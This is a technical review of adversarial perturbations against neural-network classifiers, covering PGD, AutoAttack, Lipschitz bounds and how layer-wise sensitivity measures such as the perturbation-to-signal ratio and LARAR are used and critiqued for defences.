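# Layer-Wise Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations as a Basis for Neural-Network Defences

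## Adversarial perturbations and the layers they pass through

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, chosen to make the network fail. The standard case is image classification, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one ordinary network for comparison. That network correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Under attack, it classifies 0.0% correctly. Images are the most convenient inputs for studying the problem, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) surveys attacks of the same kind on radio receivers, intrusion detectors, credit scoring and voice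 assistants.

A neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers, and a perturbation has to pass through them before it can change the answer. Somewhere in these layers, a change of a few brightness levels in an image can switch the answer from "frog" to "truck". Researchers have tried to find out where this happens, and whether a defence can protect that part of the network instead of the whole.

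### Splitting a network at a layer

A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds offsets, applies a simple nonlinear function and hands the result to the next layer. A network with $l$ layers is then a chain of functions:

$$f(x) = f_l(f_{l-1}(\dots f_2(f_1(x))\dots))$$

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, cut this chain after layer $i$ and gave each piece a name:

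$$h_i = f_i \circ \dots \circ f_1, \qquad g_i = f_l \circ \dots \circ f_{i+1}, \qquad f(x) = g_i(h_i(x))$$

The function $h_i$ is the part of the network up to and including layer $i$, and $g_i is the part after it. The outputs $h_i(x)$ of layer $i$ are called its features, or activations. $h_0$ returns the input unchanged, so $g_0$ is the whole network. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

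Let $x'$ be a perturbed version of $x$. At every depth $i$, we can compare the features $h_i(x)$ and $h_i(x')$, and $g_i$ takes only the features as input.

A residual network, or ResNet, a very common design in this literature, is not quite a chain of layers, because it has shortcuts that carry a layer's input around the next few layers and add it back in afterwards. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* (Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow, 2022) arranges a ResNet's layers in a line by placing each shortcut after the layers it bypasses, and describes this placement as somewhat arbitrary. A cut in the middle of a block therefore misses whatever the shortcut carries. Cutting only where a shortcut has rejoined the main path avoids this problem, and $f = g_i \circ h_i$ then holds exactly.

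### Budgets and norms

With no limit on its size, a perturbation proves nothing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Every attack therefore comes with a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, and a norm, which is the rule for measuring size. In the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use, an input $x'$ is adversarial for a correctly classified $x$ with class $y$ if

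$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

and $x'$ is still a valid image. Two norms dominate. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The most common budget is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Image files usually store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers divide these by 255 to scale them to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. Although each change is small, the attacker can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours) at once, each in whichever direction does the most harm.

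An $\ell_2$ budget limits the combined size of the changes across all colour values. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the attacker can move a single value by about 127 levels, or move all 3,072 by a little over 2 levels each. This explains the observation in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) that an $\ell_2$ attack can appear to concentrate on the salient parts of an image, whereas an $\ell_\infty$ attack has a cap at every pixel. Budgets under different norms can't be compared by their numbers alone. Moving every value by the full 8 levels that an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows gives an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.74, so the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is tighter for a change spread over the whole image, even though 0.5 is a much larger number than 8/255. Budgets also vary by dataset. RobustBench uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar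 pictures, a hundred classes), but 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes.

The budget limits only the input and doesn't directly limit how far $h_i(x')$ may lie from $h_i(x)$. An experimenter who wants to perturb the features at layer $i$ directly has to choose a new budget for them, and the result depends on that choice.

### One step of projected gradient descent

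The usual way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes a white-box attacker, meaning one who has the network's weights. The attacker needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct class $y$; here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. The attack raises it by changing $x$. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget one step is

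$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection that brings the result back within the budget.

For example, a colour value might be 100 in the clean image, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, so it must stay between 92 and 108. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, say 107. The attacker runs the network forward to get the loss, then runs backpropagation, which carries the derivative of the loss from the last layer back to the first and on to the input. If raising the value would raise the loss, its gradient is positive and the step takes it to 109, which the projection returns to 108. If the gradient is negative, the step takes it to 105, which is within the range. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, and the next step begins with a fresh gradient at the new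 image. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so a value with a tiny influence on the loss moves as far as one with a large influence.

Mądry and colleagues used 7 of these steps in training and 20 in their hardest PGD test on CIFAR-10. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$ from the clean image.

In the backward pass, the gradient reaches the input only through the layers in between. Changing a single layer in a way that flattens or scrambles the gradient can therefore make PGD step in useless directions, even though the inputs that fool the network still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it has made many weak defences look strong.

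### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is training on perturbed inputs generated against the current state of the network. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights using the perturbed images. Because the update changes the weights, the next batch needs a new attack.

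It isn't obvious that this should work, since PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Danskin's theorem shows that for smooth functions, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a valid direction for lowering the outer objective. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but reported that the loss still fell steadily.

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so adversarial training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation per update as ordinary training. It also lowers accuracy on clean images. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench, a much larger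 network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under attack.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attacker who has read the paper

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may succeed on images where the named one failed.

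Plain PGD can give a very loose bound on a network's robustness. Croce and Hein attribute this to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any of the network's answers.

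Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For one CIFAR-10 network from Pang and colleagues, robust accuracy was 89.48% under PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under PGD with the other loss. For a defence by Mustafa and colleagues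 that works on the network's hidden features, robust accuracy fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test. It runs the same four attacks on every defence, and a defence may happen to block them all without being robust. The adaptive attack is a stricter standard. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is fully specified, by an adversary who uses that knowledge and is restricted only by the threat model (the budget, norm and network access that the defender has stated).

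In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. Two of the techniques they describe act on particular layers. If a layer blocks the gradient, the attacker can keep it on the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The attacker can also pick an image of another class and perturb the input until its features at some inner layer match those of the chosen image.

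A defence aimed at one layer has to be tested with more than AutoAttack, because an attacker can target that layer directly. In RobustBench's results for MeanSparse, an operator inserted into a network after adversarial training, accuracy falls from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% when the attacker uses an approximate gradient for the operator. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its accuracy falls by more than half, from 18.50% to 7.40%, under a heavier attack. AutoAttack alone would not have predicted which defence would lose more accuracy.

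### What "sensitive layer" can mean

Why would a defender want to know which layer is sensitive? Cost is one reason: Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, count training time among the method's main open problems, and adversarial training of a few layers might be cheaper than training them all. (The saving is smaller than it looks, since PGD still has to send its gradient through the frozen layers to reach the input.)

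Robust models also tend to be less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the robust models on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a related architecture. Under $\ell_\infty$ budgets, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower on CIFAR-10, 8.52 on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gap is still 13.96 points when only exact architectural matches are counted. If robustness needs changes in only part of the network, leaving the rest unchanged might preserve some of that accuracy.

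Layer-wise analysis can also be used simply for diagnosis. Bakiskan and colleagues call adversarial training essentially a black-box technique, and hoped that knowing which layers are responsible for robustness would suggest how to design robust networks deliberately.

Whether a sensitive layer is the right place to defend is a separate argument, and it can't start until "sensitive" has a meaning. Researchers have used it, along with "vulnerable" and "critical", for at least five different questions:

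- Which layer enlarges the perturbation, so that the gap between clean and perturbed features is wider when it leaves the layer than when it enters?
- Behind which layer is the network fragile, in the sense that a small change made directly to $h_i(x)$ is enough to make $g_i$ fail?
- Which layers does adversarial training have to change before the network becomes robust?
- At what depth does the correct class disappear, so that nobody could recover it from $h_i(x')$ any longer?
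- Which weights does robustness depend on, so that a slight disturbance to them costs a lot of robust accuracy?

Researchers use the same vocabulary for these different questions. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls a layer vulnerable if small input perturbations shift its activations disproportionately. This definition concerns enlargement, although a shift measured from the input also includes the effects of earlier layers. When Kumari and colleagues call a layer vulnerable, they mean that $g_i$ fails under a perturbation applied at that layer. Bakiskan and colleagues mostly ask which layers need adversarial training. The answers to these questions can all differ within a single network. For example, a layer may greatly enlarge a perturbation in directions that have no effect on the output of $g_i$, and $g_i$ may fail after a tiny change to the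 features from a layer that enlarges nothing.

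## How much each layer enlarges a perturbation

Enlargement is the easiest of these meanings to measure. It is the distance between a layer's outputs for two slightly different inputs, divided by the distance between those inputs. If the outputs are twice as far apart as the inputs, the layer has enlarged that particular difference by a factor of 2.

### From one layer's gain to the whole network's

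The factor depends on which two inputs the experimenter picks. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor that any pair can produce, or more exactly the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|F(u) - F(v)\| \leq K\,\|u - v\| \quad \text{for all } u, v$$

where $F$ is the function the layer computes. If the layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, and we measure distance in the $\ell_2$ norm, then $K$ is the spectral norm of $W$, which is its largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks along a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 0.2 triples a difference that points along its first direction and shrinks one along its third to a fifth. Only the 3 matters for the Lipschitz constant, although very small singular values cause trouble of their own in autoencoders, which compress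 an input and rebuild it.

The layer's offsets don't affect the difference between the two outputs, because they cancel. ReLU, the most common nonlinear function, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It can't move two numbers further apart, so the spectral norm is still an upper limit on how much the whole layer can enlarge a perturbation.

Write $\Delta_i = \|h_i(x') - h_i(x)\|_2$ for the feature displacement at layer $i$, the distance between the layer's outputs on the clean and the perturbed image. Applying the limit at layer $i$, then at layer $i-1$, and so on back to the image gives

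$$\Delta_i \leq \sigma_{\max}(W_i)\,\Delta_{i-1} \leq \dots \leq \sigma_{\max}(W_i) \cdots \sigma_{\max}(W_1)\,\|x' - x\|_2$$

Small gains at each layer compound quickly. Twenty layers with a spectral norm of 1.2 each give a product of about 38, so a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size of 0.5 could grow to about 19. With a norm of 1.1 per layer the product is only 6.7, and with 1.5 it is more than 3,300. Halving the norm of any layer halves the bound at the output, so the bound alone gives no reason to defend early layers before late ones.

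Power iteration finds a spectral norm with little computation. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, until the vector lines up with the direction that the matrix stretches most. Because spectral norms are so easy to compute, their product across layers is arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks, according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which also warns that this bound can be far too high.

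### Why the product is too high

A perturbation grows by the full product of the spectral norms only if every layer receives it in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose that one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the bound is 100. Without a ReLU between them, the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Among the bounds compared in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), the product of the norms is the loosest. The tighter ones multiply some of the matrices together before taking a norm, which lets this kind of stretching cancel.

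ReLU loosens the bound further. For example, suppose a network's input is a single number $x$. Its first layer outputs $x$ and $-x$, ReLU sets whichever is negative to zero, and the second layer subtracts the second number from the first. Both matrices have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because at most one of the two numbers is nonzero after ReLU and the output is always $x$.

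The bound also covers every possible input, including ones that look nothing like a photograph. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore pairs it with a lower bound, the largest stretch measured on and around actual data. The true constant lies between the two.

No known algorithm can compute the true Lipschitz constant in reasonable time for networks of any useful size. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. For three layers, even approximating it to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, as *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) recounts.

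Scale is a separate problem, and it may be the worst one when looking for a sensitive layer. Multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but makes the spectral norm of the first of these layers ten times larger. A layer's absolute gain therefore depends partly on how its weights happen to be scaled. Dividing everything in the last layer by 1,000 also makes the bound 1,000 times smaller without changing any of the network's answers.

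### Measuring displacement on real images

Dividing the displacement by the size of the clean activation removes the problem of scale, since both grow together. Bakiskan and colleagues call the result the perturbation-to-signal ratio:

$$\mathrm{PSR}_i = \frac{\|h_i(x) - h_i(x')\|_p}{\|h_i(x)\|_p}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that the attack moves the layer's output by a tenth of the output's length. Bakiskan and colleagues computed the ratio after each convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters over the image), using the $\ell_2$ norm and CIFAR-10 images. In an ordinarily trained network the ratio grew sharply as the perturbation passed through the layers, while adversarial training limited its growth. The gap between the two networks grew rapidly in the early layers and more slowly in the later ones. They took this as support for their main finding that early layers matter more,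 which came from retraining parts of networks. They ran each experiment only once, so they could not give error bars.

The same ratio appears under another name in Layer Sustainability Analysis, a method that Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, built to pick out layers for defence. They call it the comparison measure. The method starts from an ordinarily trained network, attacks it, and records the comparison measure at every layer that has weights. It then takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all layers and all sampled images. A layer goes on the list of most vulnerable layers if

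$$\mathrm{CM}_i - \mu > \eta\,\sigma$$

The experimenter tunes the threshold $\eta$ for each network, so the length of the list is partly a choice.

Khalooei and colleagues also fed the networks random noise. In VGG, a plain stack of convolutional layers, the curves for random noise and for attacks rose and fell in a similar pattern from layer to layer, though attacks gave higher values. So the measure partly reflects how a layer responds to any disturbance.

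### Why a high score doesn't identify the layer responsible

A perturbation reaches layer $i$ only after every earlier layer has acted on it. Let $r_i$ be the relative displacement leaving layer $i$ (the quantity that both groups measure), and let $r_0$ be the relative size of the perturbation in the image itself. The layer's own contribution is its amplification, $a_i = r_i / r_{i-1}$. Then

$$r_i = r_0 \, a_1 a_2 \cdots a_i$$

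and a high $r_i$ may owe very little to $a_i$. Here is an invented network with four layers:

| Layer | Relative displacement arriving | Amplification | Relative displacement leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

With $\eta = 1$, Layer Sustainability Analysis would list only layer 3, which enlarges the perturbation it receives by just a fifth. Layer 1 triples the perturbation but has the lowest score in the network. Halving layer 1's amplification, with the other factors unchanged, would halve every number in the last column.

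Dividing each layer's score by the previous layer's score corrects for this, and CLAT, a later fine-tuning method, calculates its criticality ratio this way. Bakiskan and colleagues' results also hold after this correction. They plotted the mean ratios in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which the rise from one layer to the next is the amplification, and their conclusion depends on that slope rather than on the height of the curves at any one layer. A gap between the two networks that widens fastest in the early layers therefore means that adversarial training reduced amplification most there.

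Even a layer's amplification depends partly on earlier layers, because it varies with the direction of the incoming displacement, which those layers help to set. In the example with the factors of 10 and 0.1, the second layer multiplies a displacement in the second number by 10, but only after the first layer has shrunk it by the same factor. If the first layer also swapped the two numbers in its output, the second layer would enlarge the displacement that the first had already enlarged, even with the second layer's weights unchanged.

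### Holding down every layer

One response is to limit the gain of every layer without first identifying the most sensitive ones. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) constrained each linear, convolutional and aggregation layer to a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The product bound on the network's gain is then also at most 1 at any depth.

Capping only the largest singular value would leave the others free to shrink, and a signal that lost a fifth of its size at each of 20 layers would end at about 1% of where it started. Cisse and colleagues instead keep the weight matrices close to Parseval tight frames, an extension of orthogonal matrices to matrices that aren't square, whose nonzero singular values all equal 1. A small correction after each training step can maintain this:

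$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)\,W - \beta\, W W^{\top} W$$

This turns each singular value $s$ into $(1+\beta)s - \beta s^3$, which leaves 1 unchanged and moves nearby values closer to it. With $\beta = 0.1$, a singular value of 1.2 becomes about 1.15 and one of 0.8 becomes about 0.83.

Aggregation layers combine several branches. For example, a ResNet block adds its shortcut to its main path. If each branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1, their sum can have a constant of 2, and the bound for 20 such blocks in a row is 2^20, or just over a million. Taking a weighted average instead, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, keeps the bound at 1.

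The limit also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on testing with attacks. If the whole network has a constant of 1, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ size $\epsilon$ moves the list of class scores by at most $\epsilon$ and changes the difference between any two scores by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. The prediction therefore can't change if the top score leads every other score by more than $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, a lead of 0.71 is enough.

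The drawback comes from the same inequality. A network that can't enlarge the difference between an image and its perturbed copy also can't enlarge the difference between an image of a frog and one of a truck, so it is harder for the network to score one class far above the others.

*Parseval Networks* reports clean accuracy that matched the best of the time, faster training and notable improvements on adversarial examples. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) lists the test data as CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers. The experiments predate AutoAttack by three years, so the empirical gains are less trustworthy than the guarantee. Later work kept the principle but changed how the layers are built. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (Qian et al., 2018) allows a wider family of layers, with Parseval layers as a special case, and *Almost-Orthogonal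 Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) builds networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 from nearly orthogonal layers. All of these methods act on each layer separately, and none requires identifying which layer is sensitive.

### Penalising displacement where it is high

A softer alternative leaves the weights unconstrained and adds the measured displacement to the training loss. Fidel, Bitton and colleagues did this for all layers at once in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (2020). They moved each training image by a fixed $\ell_2$ distance in five random directions and penalised the resulting changes in the network's activations. They expected this to flatten the loss around the training images and make adversarial examples harder to find. This aim is risky because flattening the loss can amount to gradient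 masking.

Khalooei and colleagues penalise only the layers on their list, and use attacks where Fidel and colleagues used random directions. For each batch, the trainer generates a perturbed image $x'$ with any standard attack and then lowers

$$L(\theta, x', y) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \gamma_i \,\frac{\|h_i(x) - h_i(x')\|}{\|h_i(x)\|}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the list and $\gamma_i$ sets the weight of the penalty at each listed layer. The first term is ordinary adversarial training, and the second pulls the clean and perturbed features together.

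Their best evidence that the choice of layer matters comes from a toy problem called Moon, whose points form two interleaved half-circles. They used a small network with three hidden layers, numbered 0 to 2, and added the penalty to each layer in turn under four kinds of adversarial training. Penalising layer 2, the layer the analysis had listed, raised accuracy summed over six budgets in all four cases. Penalising layer 0 or layer 1 lowered it in seven of eight cases. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the clean and perturbed predictions, penalising layer 2 raised accuracy at a budget of 0.5 from 59.68% to 68.65%.

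But layer 2 is also the last hidden layer. Always penalising the last hidden layer, without any analysis, would have given the same result. Khalooei and colleagues reported a comparison between the listed layer and the others only for Moon, so their tables don't distinguish between the two explanations.

The experiments on image datasets compared adversarial training with and without the penalty at the listed layer. The paper is inconsistent about which layers these were. For the network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), it gives layer 2 in one place and layer 0 in another, and for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, it gives layer 0 and later layer 1. The trained versions used layer 0 and layer 1.

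| Network and data | Budget | Adversarial training | With the layer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | none | 99.36% | 98.97% |
| | 0.3 | 96.97% | 97.17% |
| | 0.4 | 71.72% | 94.60% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | none | 83.68% | 83.55% |
| | 0.03 | 72.21% | 73.35% |
| | 0.2 | 41.45% | 46.01% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | none | 82.60% | 81.81% |
| | 0.03 | 47.11% | 48.17% |
| | 0.2 | 40.01% | 42.65% |

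The large gain on MNIST appears only beyond 0.3, the maximum perturbation used in training. On CIFAR-10, the gain is about one percentage point at 0.03, which is close to the usual limit of 8/255. The paper's headline improvements of 8.52% and 7.55% on CIFAR-10 are sums of the differences over five test conditions, including one with no attack. Both average less than two percentage points per condition.

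All of these accuracies are under the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. Even the undefended VGG-19 classified 43.91% of images correctly under that attack at a budget of 0.03. Such a figure can be misleading. In *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025), an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 27.42% accuracy under the single-step attack but only 0.12% under Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD used in AutoAttack. A gain of one point under the single-step attack could easily disappear under a stronger one.

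DeepDefense starts from the product bound. Lin and colleagues argue that perturbations can grow exponentially with depth, so a defence should act at several layers. Their penalty pushes the loss gradient at each of the first three layers to point along that layer's features, so that displacements at right angles to the features should barely change the loss. It doesn't limit the gains directly. Under Auto-PGD, their network kept 57.82% accuracy, against 42.52% for adversarial training. Under the targeted version, which steers images towards particular wrong classes, adversarial training did better, with 28.04% against 19.35% for DeepDefense. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone gave 55.41% under Auto-PGD, so the other two layers contributed little. Their AutoAttack results can't be right, because they give about 86% for every network, including the undefended one, whose accuracy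 Auto-PGD had reduced to almost zero.

### LARAR and the penalty that changed sign

LARAR, the method in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, is meant to learn during training how strongly to penalise each layer. Its layer vulnerability score (LVS) is again the relative displacement, averaged over a batch. The paper takes a high score to mean that the layer itself amplifies perturbations, which doesn't follow. At the start of training, the scores were 0.1562 for the first hidden layer and 0.1715 for the second, so the second layer enlarged the relative displacement by only about 10%. By the end, the scores were 0.1247 and 0.1140, so the second layer reduced the relative displacement.

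The training loss has five parts:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} + 0.2\,L_{\mathrm{aux}} + L_{\mathrm{GA}} + 0.5\,L_{\mathrm{FS}} + 0.3\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{LVS}_i$$

The first, $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, averages the classification loss on clean and perturbed inputs. $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$ trains a small extra classifier on each hidden layer, $L_{\mathrm{GA}}$ penalises differences between the clean and perturbed loss gradients, and $L_{\mathrm{FS}}$ penalises displacement at the last hidden layer. In the final part, each layer's weight $w_i$ starts at 1 and changes during training along with the rest of the network.

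Learning the weights $w_i$ defeats the purpose of the penalty. Training lowers the loss, and the easiest way to lower $w_i \times \mathrm{LVS}_i$ is to lower $w_i$. Because the score is always positive, the weight falls at every step and can drop below zero. The final weights were −19.286 and −19.122. A negative weight rewards displacement instead of penalising it, and the reward is slightly larger for the first layer, which the paper identifies as the more vulnerable one. The paper interprets these weights as stronger regularisation of that layer.

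The weights hardly depend on the scores. The Adam optimiser rescales gradients so that a weight whose gradient consistently has the same sign moves by about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and about 1,030 steps in each of 20 epochs (passes through the training data), each weight should fall by about 20.6, close to the actual falls of 20.3 and 20.1. This also implies that both weights became negative around the end of the first epoch. The scores dropped during training, by about 20% at the first layer and 33.5% at the second, but the other parts of the loss are more likely causes. One of them, $L_{\mathrm{FS}}$, directly penalises displacement at the second layer, where the drop was larger.

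The experiment used 82,332 records of network traffic from one dataset, UNSW-NB15, with 65,865 for training and 16,467 for testing. A network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, had to label each record as normal or malicious. With LARAR, its accuracy was 95.01% on clean records, 31.45% under the single-step attack, 33.18% under PGD and 42.51% under attacks transferred from another network. With adversarial training that didn't use the layer scores, the corresponding figures were 94.88%, 27.00%, 28.70% and 38.29%. LARAR was ahead by about four points under each attack, but both methods did worse under attack than the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

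The PGD test was also weak. It took ten steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3, so it could move a feature at most 0.1 from its random starting point, while the single-step attack used the full 0.3. This probably explains why both defended networks did better under PGD, which is normally the stronger attack.

LARAR also claims to detect attacks early by raising an alarm when a layer's score passes a threshold. Computing the score requires both the clean record and its perturbed copy, but a detector in use has no clean version of the record it receives. Training took 18% longer per epoch than with the comparison method, although the abstract claims reduced computational complexity. The paper reports no AutoAttack result and leaves adaptive attacks, deeper networks and other intrusion datasets to future work.

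## How fragile the network is behind a given layer

A layer that enlarges a perturbation does little harm if the layers after it barely respond to the change. To measure their response, an experimenter can leave the image alone, perturb the features $h_i(x)$ directly, and check whether $g_i$, the rest of the network, still picks the right class. The robust accuracy of $g_i$ is

$$A_i(\epsilon_i) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\arg\max_k\, g_i(h_i(x)+\delta)_k = y \;\text{ for all } \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon_i\Big]$$

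where $\epsilon_i$ is a budget for the features at layer $i$. A low $A_i$ means high downstream fragility: the layers after layer $i$ fail easily when the perturbation starts there. At $i = 0$ the features are the image itself, so $A_0$ is ordinary robust accuracy.

PGD can attack a hidden layer with almost no modification. Backpropagation to the image already computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every layer's features, so the attacker can stop at layer $i$ and step along the sign of the gradient there. As with images, PGD gives only an upper bound on $A_i$.

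### Hidden perturbations as a training aid

In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018) perturbed hidden features during training, mainly to make networks more accurate on clean images. They reused old gradients to avoid computing a separate attack. During each backward pass, they stored the sign of the loss gradient at every convolutional block, then added these signs, multiplied by a small step size, to the features of the next batch. They did not add these perturbations at test time.

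The stored gradients come from other images, usually of other classes. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added them to the input alone, accuracy hardly changed. When they added them at all the hidden layers of an undefended CIFAR-10 network, with a step size of 0.1, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 21.72%. The fast gradient sign method, applied to the image with the same step size, lowered it only to 41.58%. The comparison is uneven because the stored gradients were added at several layers, while the fast gradient sign method changed only the image. Still, it suggests that the perturbation directions that cause errors in the later layers are largely the same across images.

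The method improved clean accuracy. A 56-layer ResNet went from 91.53% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100, and AlexNet went from 56.1% to 59.2% on ImageNet. The deeper layers contributed most. Perturbing only the earliest layers raised a VGG network's accuracy from 89.4% to 89.5%, and extending the perturbations to the deepest layers raised it to 91.3%.

The gains in robustness were less impressive. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested robustness only with the fast gradient sign method. At a budget of 0.02, their network scored 87.95%, slightly ahead of the 86.4% scored by a network trained on perturbed images. At 0.1, it scored 68.37%, well behind the other network's 77.1%.

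They looked for an explanation by computing the singular values of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input, in a small network with two hidden layers. Training on perturbed images shrank the network's response in every direction. Training on perturbed features mostly shrank it in directions where it was already weak, so the network stayed sensitive to the large variations that help to tell classes apart and that an attacker can also exploit.

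### A budget for features

Kumari and colleagues started from networks that had already been through adversarial training, and tested whether they were as robust at their hidden layers as at the input. This required a budget for each layer. A limit of 8/255 means something for colour values, but features have no fixed range. So they attacked the images with PGD, recorded how far the features moved, and set

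$$\epsilon_i \propto \operatorname{mean}_x \|h_i(x) - h_i(x')\|_\infty$$

This is the average feature displacement, measured by the feature that moves furthest. Unlike a spectral norm, it doesn't depend on how a layer's weights are scaled, because the budget grows or shrinks with the features.

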